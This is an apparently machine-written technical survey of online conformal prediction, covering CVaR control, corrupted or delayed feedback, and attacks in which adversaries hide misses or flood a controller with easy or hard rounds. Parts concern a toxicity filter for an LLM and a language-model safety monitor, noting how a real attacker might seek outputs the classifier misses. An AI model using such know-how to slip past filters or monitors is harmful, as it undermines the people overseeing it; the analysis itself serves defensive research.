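Truncation works with any underlying method, so a user could combine it with a drift detector such as DriftOCP and gain a long-run guarantee that DriftOCP lacks. But the theorem about disagreement covers only independent draws from one distribution, so it does not bound how often the combination would output full sets under drift. Gui and colleagues list producing informative sets under drift, while still meeting the constraint, as an open problem.

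### Predicting the threshold from recent errors

In *Online Conformal Prediction via Online Optimization*, Areces, Mohri and colleagues (2025) compare ACI and its descendants to a "bang-bang" controller, which holds a quantity steady by switching between two extremes, like a heater that is either fully on or off. They instead predict where the threshold should be, much as PID's scorecaster does. In the simplest version, the threshold is a multiple of the last score plus a constant, and the controller adjusts the multiplier and the constant after each round.

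The constant preserves the long-run guarantee. It moves exactly like the basic threshold, so the same adding-up argument applies as long as the scores and the predicted part stay bounded. If the right threshold is a linear function of the chosen past data and the steps shrink suitably, the chance of a miss in each round also converges to α.

Choosing the step size involves the same conflict as before. The threshold converges fastest when the steps shrink almost as fast as 1/t, but the long-run bound then becomes useless. Constant steps give the tightest long-run bound, but the threshold does not converge.

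How much the prediction helps depends on the forecasting model. For Microsoft stock with one simple model, successive errors had a correlation of only 0.19, and the linear method's sets were slightly wider than the basic controller's (0.853 against 0.830). With the Prophet model, the correlation was 0.95 and the linear method's sets were 13% narrower. Like PID's scorecaster, the linear method has more to predict when the forecasting model is weak.

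The most convincing test used electricity demand in Texas. Areces and colleagues registered their design and settings before the data existed, then gave the competing methods an unfair advantage by tuning them on the test data. On about 5,000 five-minute readings from December 2024 and January 2025, the linear method's sets averaged 691 in size, against 978 for the basic controller and 779 for the best version of PID. All 78 registered comparisons favoured the linear method at the 5% significance level. But the readings cover only 18 days, and successive errors had a correlation of 0.94, which is close to ideal for this approach. When errors are independent, the last score contains no information about the next one, so the drawback that Gui and colleagues describe remains.

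### Coverage against width

*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) measures the width of the sets, which disagreement does not, and finds a worse conflict. In this setting, the controller issues an interval between 0 and 1 in each round before seeing the outcome. The benchmark is the shortest single interval that, in hindsight, would have covered the target share of outcomes.

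If the outcomes arrive in random order, a controller can match the benchmark's width while its coverage falls short of the target by an amount that shrinks to zero. No controller can do this if an adversary chooses the sequence. For example, suppose the target is 50% and the outcomes in the first half of the sequence are spread between 0 and 0.01. In the second half, they either spread across the whole range from 0 to 1 or shrink to between 0 and 0.0001. The best fixed interval is at most 0.01 wide in the first case and at most 0.0001 wide in the second.

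The data in the first half don't show which case the controller is in. If it covers those outcomes and the range then shrinks, its average width is at least 0.005, about 50 times the benchmark. If it doesn't cover them, it has to cover the second half, and if the range then expands, its average width is about 0.5, also about 50 times the benchmark. Srinivas uses a more general construction to prove that any method whose coverage approaches the target on every sequence must have far wider intervals than the benchmark in the worst case.

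A controller can keep its intervals reasonably narrow if it accepts more misses. Srinivas gives an algorithm that keeps one interval until it has missed too often, then replaces it with an enlarged copy of the shortest interval that would have been good enough so far. To stay within μ times the benchmark's width, the algorithm exceeds the allowed number of misses by a factor of order log(1/w)/log μ, where w is the smallest width that matters to the user. With w = 0.001 and μ = 10, this expression equals 3. No algorithm can do much better, even a randomized one. Because this one is deterministic, an adversary gains nothing by seeing the whole history.

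Protection against arbitrary sequences can also cause extra misses on stable data. Any algorithm with such a width guarantee on every sequence must exceed the allowed number of misses by a multiplicative factor on some sequence of independent draws. The coverage constraint of Gui and colleagues can be met without worsening the rate because it does not limit width, and their method relies on full sets to enforce it.

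The benchmark suits some users better than others. A single interval that covers 90% of all outcomes is shortest when it leaves out the 10% that are hardest to cover. If crises make up less than a tenth of all hours, the shortest such interval for the lending service misses the outcome in every crisis.

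## Controlling rare, severe losses

Suppose a controller holds the average loss at 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 1,000 rounds, an opponent can cause a loss of 1 in 50 rounds and leave the other 950 at 0, and the average will still be 0.05. A loss of 0.05 in every round would give the same average, but no single round would do much harm.

In the worst 5% of rounds, which is 50 rounds, the average loss is 1 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. This average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 95% level. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) contrasts it with value at risk (VaR), the amount that losses stay within 95% of the time.

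VaR marks where the tail begins but doesn't measure how bad the losses beyond that point are. Suppose 20 rounds out of 1,000 lose 1, another 80 lose 0.5 and the rest lose nothing. The VaR is 0.5. The worst 50 rounds consist of the 20 losses of 1 and 30 losses of 0.5, so the CVaR is 0.70. If the 20 largest losses shrank to 0.6, the CVaR would drop to 0.54, but the VaR would still be 0.5. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) prefer CVaR for this reason in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*. A controller that counts misses has the same weakness as VaR, since it limits how often scores exceed the threshold but not by how much.

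### Turning the tail into an ordinary average

CVaR is difficult to control round by round. Nobody knows which rounds will be among the worst 5% until the end, and one new large loss can push an earlier one out of that group. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula avoids the need to sort the losses:

CVaR = the minimum over c of [ c + average of max(R_t − c, 0)/(1 − β) ]

Here R_t is the loss in round t, β is the level (0.95 in these examples) and c is a trial cut-off for the start of the tail. The table applies the formula to the example with 20 losses of 1 and 80 of 0.5.

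| Cut-off c | Average loss above c | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 1.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The lowest value, 0.70, is the CVaR, and the cut-off that produces it is the VaR. For any fixed c, the expression in brackets is an average over rounds, so an online controller can hold it at a target. A badly chosen cut-off can overstate the tail loss but cannot understate it.

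### One update for the cut-off and one for the decision

Chen and colleagues' 2025 method sets a limit on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) in advance, using past cases drawn from the same distribution as future ones. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) also extends conformal risk control to CVaR. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026), also by Chen and colleagues, develops an online controller for data from any source.

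In this method, a larger decision parameter means more risk, the opposite of the threshold q_t. The parameter, λ_t, could be the highest toxicity score that a filter lets through or the share of a portfolio held in stocks. The target α now applies to CVaR. Each round has four steps:

1. Act with the current λ_t and observe the loss R_t.
2. Compute a charge, c_t + max(R_t − c_t, 0)/(1 − β), which is the expression in the formula for a single round.
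3. Outer update: set λ_{t+1} = λ_t − γ(charge − α), where γ is the step size.
4. Inner update: choose the next cut-off to minimise the total charge over all past losses, plus a penalty for being far from the middle of the loss range.

The penalty stops a few early losses from moving the cut-off too far. It grows at most like √t, while the total charge can grow like t, so the data eventually outweigh the penalty. The outer update is the one Lekeufack and colleagues use for decisions, with the charge in place of the loss.

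Suppose β = 0.95, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, and losses have been so rare that the cut-off is at 0. Each round without a loss raises λ by 0.005. A loss of 1 incurs a charge of 20 and lowers λ by 0.995, nearly its whole range, so λ needs 199 rounds without a loss to recover. An opponent who waits for each recovery can therefore cause a loss of 1 once every 200 rounds. The average loss over the worst ten of those 200 rounds is 0.1, which equals the target.

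The inner update is necessary because a fixed cut-off c can make the controller far too cautious. If c is fixed at 0.5, the charge is at least 0.5 even when nothing goes wrong, so λ falls in every round and the system eventually shuts down. If c is fixed at 0, every loss is multiplied by 20, so a steady loss of 0.05 incurs a charge of 1 although its CVaR is only 0.05. The inner update only measures the tail, so the controller also needs the outer update to reduce the risk.

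The cut-off starts at 0.5, the middle of the range, which makes the controller cautious at first. With the settings above, λ falls in each of the first 16 rounds even if there are no losses.

A moving cut-off can also hide risk. If c_t matched every loss in advance, each charge would equal the loss, so the average charge would be the average loss and give the tail no extra weight. The proof therefore shows that the inner update does neither much worse nor much better than the best fixed cut-off. The first bound keeps the cut-off from driving λ down indefinitely, and the second ensures that a low average charge means a low CVaR.

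### What the guarantee is worth

The guarantee holds for any sequence of bounded losses, provided the loss drops to its minimum whenever λ falls below its normal range. As with the basic controller, it also holds if an opponent works out λ_t and c_t before choosing the next loss.

The excess over the target shrinks like 1/√T, compared with 1/T for an average loss, because learning the cut-off adds an error that grows like √T.

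No algorithm can learn the cut-off at a faster rate in the worst case. Suppose each round has a 5% chance of a loss of 1 and otherwise no loss. Every cut-off between 0 and 1 then has the same expected charge. But by chance, slightly more or fewer than 5% of rounds will have a loss, so one end of the range will do better in hindsight, typically by an amount proportional to √T, and no algorithm can predict which end.

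For losses between 0 and 1, the average charge exceeds the target by at most C_1√(T + 1)/T + C_2/T, where

C_1 = max(1, β/(1 − β)) · (3/4 + 1/(4(1 − β)))

At β = 0.95, C_1 is 19 × 5.75, or about 109. The table shows the excess that the C_1 term allows.

| Level β | C_1 | After 10,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5.25 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.85 | 13.7 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 0.90 | 29.25 | 0.29 | 0.029 |
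| 0.95 | 109 | 1.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 2,549 | 25.5 | 2.5 |

No loss can exceed 1, so a bound that permits an excess above 1 is uninformative. At the 95% level, the bound is uninformative after 10,000 rounds, and after a million it allows a CVaR of about 0.21 against a target of 0.1. At the 99% level, it is uninformative even after a million rounds. These figures are worst-case limits, and the controller may do far better in practice.

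A simpler controller that limits only the average loss has a much tighter bound on CVaR. If losses are never negative, CVaR at the 95% level is at most 20 times the average loss, so holding the average at 0.005 keeps CVaR within 0.1. If the step is 0.05 and some available setting always prevents losses, the basic update lets total losses exceed their allowance by at most 21. After T rounds, this excess adds at most 20 × 21/T to the CVaR bound, or 0.042 when T is 10,000.

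This amounts to fixing the cut-off at 0, which, as described above, is too strict when small losses are common and harmless. Against an opponent who causes only total losses, it does no worse than a learned cut-off, because both allow one total loss in every 200 rounds. Whether learning the cut-off is worthwhile therefore depends on how many small losses the user will tolerate.

### Filtering toxic answers

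Chen and colleagues' 2026 paper tests the controller on responses from Llama 3.2-3B, a small open language model, to prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. A filter rejects every candidate response with a machine toxicity score above λ_t. The loss is the highest "human" toxicity score among the remaining responses, or 0 if the filter rejects every candidate and the model declines to answer.

The "human" scores came from Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, not from people. The machine scores came from a version of Detoxify that the researchers had retrained on only the most and least toxic comments in a large collection, so that the two sets of scores would differ.

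In one test, the toxicity of the sampled responses stayed stable. In the second, the sampling increasingly favoured toxic responses, and the third added sudden jumps up and down. The main results use the 85% level, a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.05, and leave out the first 100 rounds. CVaR settled close to the target in all three tests, but fluctuated more when the data shifted. In the two tests with shifts, the filter became much stricter over time.

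The researchers compared the online controller with a fixed filter, which they calibrated on the first 1,000 samples using their 2025 method. The fixed filter kept CVaR well below the target in all three tests, including those with shifts. The experiment therefore shows that the online controller can be less strict than a fixed filter while staying near the target, but it does not show that the controller prevents harm that a fixed filter would let through. The fixed filter is strict partly by design, because the 2025 method leaves a safety margin for random variation.

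The results don't show how useful the filtered model was. Chen and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a model can meet any risk limit by never answering, and that too much caution makes it less useful. The 2026 experiment tracks CVaR and the filter's setting, neither of which measures how often the model declined to answer.

The paper calls the two tests with shifts adversarial, but the sampling in them followed a schedule that didn't depend on the filter's setting. The sampling also favoured responses with high machine scores, which the filter catches most easily. A real attacker would look for responses that people find toxic but the machine rates as harmless.

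### Dividing money between stocks and bonds

The other experiment divides a portfolio between the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and ten-year US government bonds. λ is the share in stocks, and the target is an average loss of 1% over the worst 15% of days. The researchers tested the controller on data from 1991–2001, 2009–2018 and all of 1991–2025, and measured CVaR over rolling windows of 180 days. They compared the controller with a fixed share of stocks that met the target over the first 1,000 days.

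Over the 35 years, the fixed portfolio's tail risk rose sharply in the 2008 financial crisis and again after the COVID-19 pandemic began. The controller moved money out of stocks in both periods. Its CVaR rose only modestly and stayed near 1% on average. This is the best evidence for the method, since the shifts were real and the fixed portfolio failed.

The paper's main text describes the fixed portfolio as too cautious in the two shorter periods, but according to the appendix, the portfolio's CVaR eventually rose above the target in 1991–2001.

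The guarantee doesn't explain these results. The 35 years contain about 8,800 trading days. If daily losses span 20 percentage points, the C_1 term alone allows an excess of about 2.9 points, nearly three times the target. The proof also assumes that some setting of λ always keeps the loss at its minimum, but a portfolio held entirely in bonds can still lose money.

The paper doesn't report the portfolios' returns, so we don't know how much return was given up to lower the risk. A controller that sells stocks after large losses and buys them back slowly may miss part of the recovery. Both experiments compare the controller only with fixed settings, so they don't show whether it does better than the basic update with a stricter target for the average loss. The portfolio experiment also didn't include a reactive opponent, since the historical prices were the same whatever the controller did.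 The highest level in either experiment was 90%, whereas Rockafellar and Uryasev list 90%, 95% and 99% as the commonly used levels.

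## What happens when reports of hits and misses are false or missing

A controller with a 10% target holds the rate of reported misses at 10%, and the true rate follows only if the reports are honest. Call a miss that someone reports as a hit a hidden miss, and a hit that someone reports as a miss an invented miss. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

true misses − αT = (q_{T+1} − q_1)/η + hidden misses − invented misses

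With η = 0.05 and scores between 0 and 1, misses can exceed the allowance by at most 21 if all reports are honest. Each hidden miss raises that limit by one, so an opponent who hides 500 misses can cause as many as 521 misses above the allowance.

### How far the true miss rate drifts

If reporters steadily hide a share h of all misses, the reported miss rate is 1 − h times the true rate. As long as the threshold stays in its normal range, the controller holds the reported rate at α in the long run, so the true rate is α/(1 − h). With α = 10%, hiding half of the misses raises the true rate to 20%, and hiding 80% raises it to 50%. If reporters hide more than 90%, even a miss in every round produces a reported rate below 10%, so the threshold falls without limit.

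Random errors work in the opposite direction. Suppose every report flips with probability p, whatever the true result. If the true miss rate is m, the reported rate is m(1 − p) + (1 − m)p. Setting this equal to α gives

m = (α − p)/(1 − 2p)

With p = 0.05 and a 10% target, the true miss rate is about 5.6%, so the sets are wider than they need to be. The rate falls below the target because hits outnumber misses nine to one, so random flips turn far more hits into reported misses than misses into reported hits. At p = 0.1, the formula gives a true miss rate of zero. Above that, even full sets produce too many reported misses, and the threshold rises forever.

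A test with random flips can therefore make a controller look safe under corruption, although an opponent who wants misses would hide them.

### A bound for any pattern of false reports

Wang and colleagues prove a limit that holds for every pattern of flips. With H hidden and I invented misses, the gap between the true miss rate and the target is at most

(B + η)/(ηT) + |I − H|/T + max(αH, (1 − α)I)/T

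The first term is the ordinary bound for honest reports, which shrinks over time. The second is the imbalance between invented and hidden misses, which cancel each other if they are equally common. The third accounts for drift in the threshold. Honest reports bring the threshold back whenever it leaves the range from zero to B, but false reports can push it further out. Each invented miss raises it by η(1 − α) when it is already above B, and each hidden miss lowers it by ηα when it is already below zero.

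For random flips, the last two terms add up to at most about 2p, plus a small allowance for chance. At p = 0.05, 2p is 10 percentage points, while the gap calculated above is 4.4 points. The bound is loose partly because it adds the imbalance and the drift, which partly offset each other here.

### Filtering out impossible reports

A miss is impossible when the threshold is at B or above, and a hit is impossible when it is below zero, so a report of either must be false. Wang and colleagues' first defence, filtering, replaces such a report with the opposite result before updating the threshold. When the threshold is between 0 and B, filtering uses every report as given.

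Filtering keeps the threshold in its normal band, which removes the third term of the bound. The second term then counts only false reports from rounds when the threshold was between 0 and B. For random flips, this term is about p times the share of such rounds, and at most half the corruption term for the standard controller. But at p = 0.05 the threshold rarely leaves its range, so filtering changes little and the true miss rate stays near 5.6%.

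It also does little to stop an opponent who hides every miss. The threshold falls to zero and then stays between −0.005 and 0.045. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the controller still misses in at least 95% of rounds.

Filtering helps once honest reporting resumes. Without it, 1,000 rounds of hidden misses lower the threshold from 0.4 to −4.6, and the controller then needs about 100 misses to bring it back to zero. With filtering, the threshold is already about zero when honest reporting resumes.

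### Probing the reporter

The second defence, active compensation, uses selected rounds as probes to learn how the reports are wrong. In each probe, the controller issues either a full set, which always hits, or an empty set, which always misses, so the report can be checked against a known result. A share 1 − α of the probes use full sets and the rest use empty sets, so the probes miss at about the target rate.

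For random flips, the controller probes at the start and estimates the flip probability p from the share of false reports. From then on, it replaces each report r (1 for a miss, 0 for a hit) with

(r − p)/(1 − 2p)

If each report has a 20% chance of being wrong (p = 0.2), a reported miss counts as 1.33 misses and a reported hit as −0.33. The average is then 0.8 × (−0.33) + 0.2 × 1.33 = 0 after a true hit and 1 after a true miss, so the errors cancel over time. However, the threshold swings more because these values are larger than the usual 1 and 0, and at p = 0.45 they grow to 5.5 and −4.5.

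If the number of probes grows along with the number of rounds, the gap between the miss rate and the target shrinks to zero with high probability. But the proven bound is weak at realistic sizes. With p = 0.2, 50 probes and 95% confidence, its estimation-error term is about 60 percentage points. Reducing that term to one point takes roughly 170,000 probes.

The typical error is smaller. With fifty probes at p = 0.2, the estimate is usually off by about 0.06. By calculation, a single deployment could then easily settle at a miss rate of 2.5% or 17.5%. Overestimating p is the dangerous mistake, because the controller then treats real misses as noise.

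Wang and colleagues also consider false reports that follow no probability law, as long as the reports don't switch between true and false too often. They divide time into frames of Δ rounds and probe in the first round of each frame. If that report is false, the controller reverses every report in the rest of the frame, and otherwise it accepts them, so reports that are always false are as useful as reports that are always true.

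The guarantee depends on f, the largest number of rounds in a frame whose reports are unlike the first, meaning true when the first was false or the other way round. The gap is at most

(B + 3η)/(ηT) + f/Δ + f/T

With 10,000 rounds in frames of 100, f = 5 and η = 0.05, this is 5.3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues describe f as a limit on how often the reporter's state can switch, but their formula counts rounds rather than switches, so a single switch halfway through a frame of 100 rounds counts as 50.

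The corresponding bounds are always at least 100 points for the standard controller and 50 points for the filtered one. Neither controller can do much here because the model allows long stretches in which every report is false.

### Tests on images and photo ratings

Wang and colleagues tested random flips on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They ran the controller on 10,000 images with a 10% target miss rate and 50 probes, and averaged the results over 10,000 trials. The standard controller's coverage rose from the 90% target to nearly 100%, and its sets grew to include almost all 100 labels. Filtering produced much smaller sets, but its coverage was still above the target. Active compensation stayed close to 90% at every flip probability p tested and nearly matched a version that was given the true p. The spread between trials grew with p.

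Filtering probably helped here because the score was 1 minus the model's probability for a label. Filtering keeps the threshold near 1, but with this score even a threshold of 0.98 excludes every label with a probability below 2%, leaving at most 50. In the price example, the same threshold gives an interval of $98 either side of the forecast, hardly better than $100.

The second test used AVA, a collection of photographs that people rated from 1 to 10 for beauty. A network predicted the average rating of each of 15,557 photographs, and the researchers ran 1,000 trials. In the main setting, the reporter had a 0.5% chance each round of switching between honest and reversed reports. On average, each honest or reversed stretch therefore lasted 200 rounds, and half of all reports were false.

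With frequent probes, active compensation kept coverage close to 90%. As probes became rarer, its information about the reporter became outdated and coverage drifted above the target. The average set was smallest at an intermediate probe frequency, because frequent probes add many full sets. When the reporter's state lasted longer, the controller could probe less often, and at the best frequency its sets were almost as small as with honest reports.

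### What probing costs, and who can see it

At a 10% target, fifty probes consist of 45 full sets and five empty sets, which are certain to miss. In the price example, the full sets would stop the service from lending for 45 hours. The published schedule issues the full sets first, so if the probes are spread over the whole run, the deliberate misses all fall in roughly the last tenth of it. The probes meet the target on average, but a deliberate miss may be unacceptable in medicine or driving.

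A reporter who only hides misses causes a worse problem, because the correction for random flips assumes that hits and misses are equally likely to flip. Suppose the reporter hides half of all misses and reports every hit correctly. The reports on all 45 full-set probes are then correct, while about half of those on the five empty-set probes are false. The controller estimates that about 6% of reports flip at random, so it discounts reported misses. This raises the calculated true miss rate to about 29%, compared with 20% without any correction. Estimating separate error rates for hits and misses would avoid this, but only the five empty-set probes could reveal hidden misses.

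An opponent can also recognise the probes. They follow a fixed schedule (the first 50 rounds, or the first round of every frame), and anyone who can see the prediction set will notice that it is full or empty. The opponent can then tell the truth in those rounds and lie in all the others. The model of random flips assumes this doesn't happen. The frame model allows it, but f is then Δ − 1, and with frames of 100 rounds the bound is at least 99 percentage points. Randomising the schedule would help only if the reporter can't see the sets. Both experiments used random flips that did not respond to the threshold or the probes, so neither tested such an opponent.

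### Wrong labels at a known rate

When the controller receives a label and not just a hit or miss, it can correct for noise without probing. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (Xi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies noise that replaces the correct label, with known probability ε, with a random one from all K labels. A small prediction set rarely contains a random label, so most replacements look like misses and the threshold rises too far.

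Their correction subtracts the expected number of false misses. If u is the share of all labels that the current set leaves out, the controller replaces the reported result r with

(r − εu)/(1 − ε)

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, a set of 13 labels gives u = 0.987. With 15% noise, a reported miss still counts as about one miss, but a reported hit counts as −0.17 misses. Each reported hit therefore lowers the threshold by 0.27η instead of 0.1η, which offsets the false misses.

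In a test with those settings, a 10% target and steps that shrink over time, the uncorrected controller ended 8.4 percentage points from the target and averaged 171 labels per set. The correction reduced the gap to 0.18 points and the average set to 13 labels. The uncorrected sets would have kept growing in a longer run, because they would have to include at least a third of all labels before the reported miss rate could fall to 10%.

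With the correction, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. For a constant step of 0.05, 15% noise and 10,000 rounds, the gap in the average chance of a miss is at most about 2.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Random noise causes this slower rate, because even a perfect correction is right only on average.

Xi and colleagues suggest estimating the noise rate from historical data. An error in that estimate shifts the miss rate. If the true noise rate is 15% and the controller uses 20%, the miss rate settles at about 15% instead of 10%. The correction also depends on labels being replaced at random. An opponent can defeat it by changing only the labels that would be misses, which also defeats Wang and colleagues' correction.

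### When reports are missing or late

Missing reports are less harmful than false ones, provided the controller can detect which reports are missing. The table shows how quickly the gap between the miss rate and the target shrinks in different settings.

| What the controller learns | Rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hit or miss after every round | 1/T | Any data |
| Hit or miss up to d rounds late | d/T | Any data and delays |
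| The same, with at most K pending rounds tracked | (d/T)^(K/(K+1)) | On average over the controller's random choices |
| Hit or miss in randomly chosen rounds | 1/T | On average, with known reporting probabilities |
| Hit or miss always, true outcome only after a hit | 1/T with the basic update | Any data |
| Only outcomes it requests instead of issuing a set | T^(−1/3) | On average, with data fixed in advance; limits excess misses only |

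Suppose 10% of hours are turbulent and reports are missing at random from four-fifths of them, while every calm hour has a report. A controller that skips rounds without reports holds the miss rate at 10% among the hours with reports. If it misses in every turbulent hour, the miss rate across all hours is about 17%.

The update in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) corrects for this by dividing the step by the probability of a report. A reported miss in a turbulent hour then raises the threshold by 0.225 instead of 0.045, because it stands for five such hours. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) identifies this as inverse probability weighting, a standard method for missing data, and gives a long-run guarantee for expected coverage. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone,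 2025) adds a way to use prior knowledge and proves low regret as well as long-run coverage.

The weighting fails if misses are more or less likely to be reported than hits. A reporter who leaves out half of all misses raises the true miss rate to 18%, almost as much as one who reports that half as hits. Counting every unreported round as a miss prevents this, because every unreported miss is then counted. But unreported hits are also counted as misses, which makes the sets too wide. If more than 10% of rounds have no report, the threshold rises until every set includes all possible outcomes.

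Under semi-bandit feedback, outcomes are visible only after a hit. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) gives the example of a search tool whose user can point out the right document only if it is among the results. The paper's method assumes independent draws from one distribution.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* drops that assumption and allows an adversary who reacts to past rounds, while still aiming for small sets. Its algorithm, OCP-Unlock+, chooses at random among K candidate thresholds, favouring those that have performed well. After a hit, it can compute how every candidate would have done. After a miss, it can infer only that all smaller thresholds would have missed too, so it must estimate the results for the larger ones.

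The paper gives a high-probability limit on excess misses, with a main term of order √(K ln K/T). The limit also includes a term that depends on the run, and part of that term equals the excess miss rate the limit is supposed to control, so the inequality proves little on its own. Comparing the algorithm with the candidate that always issues the full set gives a usable limit. With 200 candidates and a 15% target, this limit guarantees a miss rate within the target only after more than 800,000 rounds.

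The ImageNet experiment used these settings but ran for only 50,000 rounds. Over 50 runs, the miss rate still approached 15%, both with a fixed score function and with one that changed over time. The sets were larger than those of MVP, a benchmark with full feedback. On aircraft wing data, OCP-Unlock+ had a miss rate below the 10% target and again used larger sets.

**No reports on issued sets.** *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) considers a controller that in each round either issues a set, and gets no report on it, or asks for the true outcome. The paper's example is a safety monitor for language models that either judges an input itself or passes it to a person or a stronger model. Over T rounds, the controller asks at random in a share T^(−1/3) of them, which is 1% when T is a million. It uses the answers to estimate how well each candidate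 threshold would have done.

Each request for an answer counts as a miss. Even so, expected coverage over T rounds falls short of the user's chosen level by an amount that shrinks like T^(−1/3). With 100 candidate thresholds, the shortfall is provably at most about 25 percentage points after 10,000 rounds and 5 points after a million. The guarantee doesn't depend on honest reports about the issued sets, but it assumes that the requested answers are true and that the adversary fixed the data in advance.

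**Late reports.** *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) proves that the earlier limit for a fixed delay of d rounds also holds when delays vary between zero and d. A reporter who reports hits at once and delays reports of misses by up to ten hourly rounds can therefore raise the limit by at most ten misses.

Tracking every pending round can be expensive, for example when a hospital has to follow up each patient. If the controller can track only K rounds at once, Wang and Simeone have it choose which rounds to track at random and give more weight to the reports it receives. The gap then shrinks like (d/T)^(K/(K+1)). With K = 1, d = 100 and T = 1,000,000, this is 1 percentage point, ignoring constants, compared with 0.01 points when the controller tracks every round. A capacity of order ln(T/d), about 9 in this example, restores the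 full rate, even though up to 101 reports can be pending.

The limit on excess misses also depends on how the controller uses late reports. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a version of ACI in which the report on a forecast made ten rounds ahead affects only the level used ten rounds later. This amounts to ten separate controllers that take turns. With Gibbs and Candès's step of 0.005, the limit rises from 181 misses to 1,810. A single shared level that reacts to each report when it arrives would have a limit of about 190.

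Separate controllers also adapt more slowly. In the price example, ten controllers take about 120 rounds to raise the threshold from 0.4 to 0.9, because each needs 12 misses of its own. A shared threshold with a ten-round delay reaches 0.9 in about 22 rounds, but misses that have occurred but not yet been reported then raise it to about 1.4. The sets remain full for nearly 80 rounds afterwards.

El Halabi and Brandt's simulations suggest that users should compare the delay with how long past errors remain informative. When neighbouring errors had a correlation of 0.99, errors ten rounds apart still had a correlation of about 0.90, but when neighbouring errors had a correlation of 0.6, errors ten rounds apart were almost uncorrelated. For errors of this kind, the ratio of the delay to the time that errors remained informative explained the quality of the intervals much better than the delay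 alone. The ratio explained less when only the size of the errors persisted or when the data switched between regimes.

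## Attackers who choose the data but do not falsify it

An attacker can harm a controller's users even if every report of a hit or miss is true. The long-run guarantee limits how many misses occur, but not when they occur or whom they affect. Someone who influences the true data can therefore time misses for the worst moments or shift them onto other people. The figures for these attacks were calculated from the basic update, not measured in experiments.

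### Saving misses for the rounds that matter

A trader can exploit the cycle of nine hits and one miss that keeps the basic controller exactly on a 10% target. Suppose the lending service lends $1,000 in most hours but $100,000 in every tenth hour. A trader who knows this schedule does nothing for nine calm hours, then moves the price far outside the interval in the tenth. The misses then affect $100,000 of every $109,000 lent, or 92%.

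The trader can also cause the misses consecutively. With η = 0.05, the threshold falls from 0.400 to 0 if the price stays at the forecast for 80 hours. The trader can then cause 23 misses in a row before the interval covers every price, compared with 14 when starting from 0.400. Waiting longer doesn't extend the streak, because the threshold can't fall below −0.005. A smaller step allows a longer streak, such as 223 misses at η = 0.005, although the threshold then needs 800 hits to fall from 0.400 to 0.

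These streaks require that the trader can produce the maximum score at will and that forecast errors are close to zero during the wait. In an ordinary market with errors of up to $40, occasional misses keep the threshold from falling far below its usual level, so the trader can save very little. The attack on the large loans requires less, because the nine hours in between only have to be ordinary hits.

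The service can reduce the problem by controlling a loss measured in dollars instead of rounds, which the general update of Feldman and colleagues allows. A miss on a $100,000 loan would then count 100 times as much as a miss on a $1,000 loan.

### Easy rounds that use up other people's protection

An attacker who can't alter other people's data can still lower the threshold that protects those people. Suppose the service uses one controller for loans against many tokens and treats each loan as a round. The attacker takes out many small loans against a token whose price barely moves, so these rounds are always hits.

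Let ν be the attacker's share of all rounds. Over T rounds, the controller holds the number of misses near αT. None of them fall in the attacker's rounds, so they all fall in the other (1 − ν)T rounds, and everyone else's miss rate is

α/(1 − ν)

With a 10% target and an attacker who supplies half the rounds (ν = 0.5), the miss rate on everyone else's rounds is 20%. The formula assumes that the attacker's share is constant, that all rounds share one threshold, and that the run is long enough for the long-run bound to be tight. At this target, it holds until the attacker supplies 90% of the rounds, when all the other rounds are misses.

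An attacker who controls half of all rounds can lower the threshold quickly. If everyone else's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and η = 0.05, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8, with 90% of the drop in about the first 90 rounds.

Supplying half of all rounds therefore does as much damage as hiding half of all misses. But the defences that Wang and colleagues developed are designed to detect false reports, and this attack does not use any.

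### Hard rounds that widen everyone else's sets

The attacker can also do the opposite and take out loans against a token so unstable that every round is a miss. These rounds use up νT of the αT permitted misses, so everyone else's miss rate falls to

(α − ν)/(1 − ν)

At ν = 0.05, this is 5.3% instead of 10%, but the lower rate comes from wider intervals and therefore smaller loans.

If ν is above α, the attacker alone produces more misses than the target allows. The threshold climbs until the sets contain every possible outcome, because enough of the attacker's rounds become hits only at that point. The service then lends to no one. This assumes that the attacker can produce scores above any threshold below the maximum score B.

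The table shows the results of both formulas for a 10% target. The widths are calculated assuming that everyone else's forecast errors follow a normal distribution and that the step is small enough to keep the threshold steady.

| Attacker's share of rounds | Others' miss rate if the attacker always causes hits | Others' intervals | Others' miss rate if the attacker always causes misses | Others' intervals |
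|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5% | 2% narrower | 5.3% | 18% wider |
| 9% | 11.0% | 3% narrower | 1.1% | 55% wider |
| 25% | 13.3% | 9% narrower | about 0% | full range |
| 50% | 20% | 22% narrower | about 0% | full range |
| 80% | 50% | 59% narrower | about 0% | full range |

An attacker needs far fewer rounds to make the controller useless than to make it unsafe. Just over 10% of rounds are enough to force full sets, while doubling everyone else's miss rate takes 50%. With a stricter target of α = 0.01, just over 1% of rounds are enough to force full sets, but doubling the miss rate still takes half.

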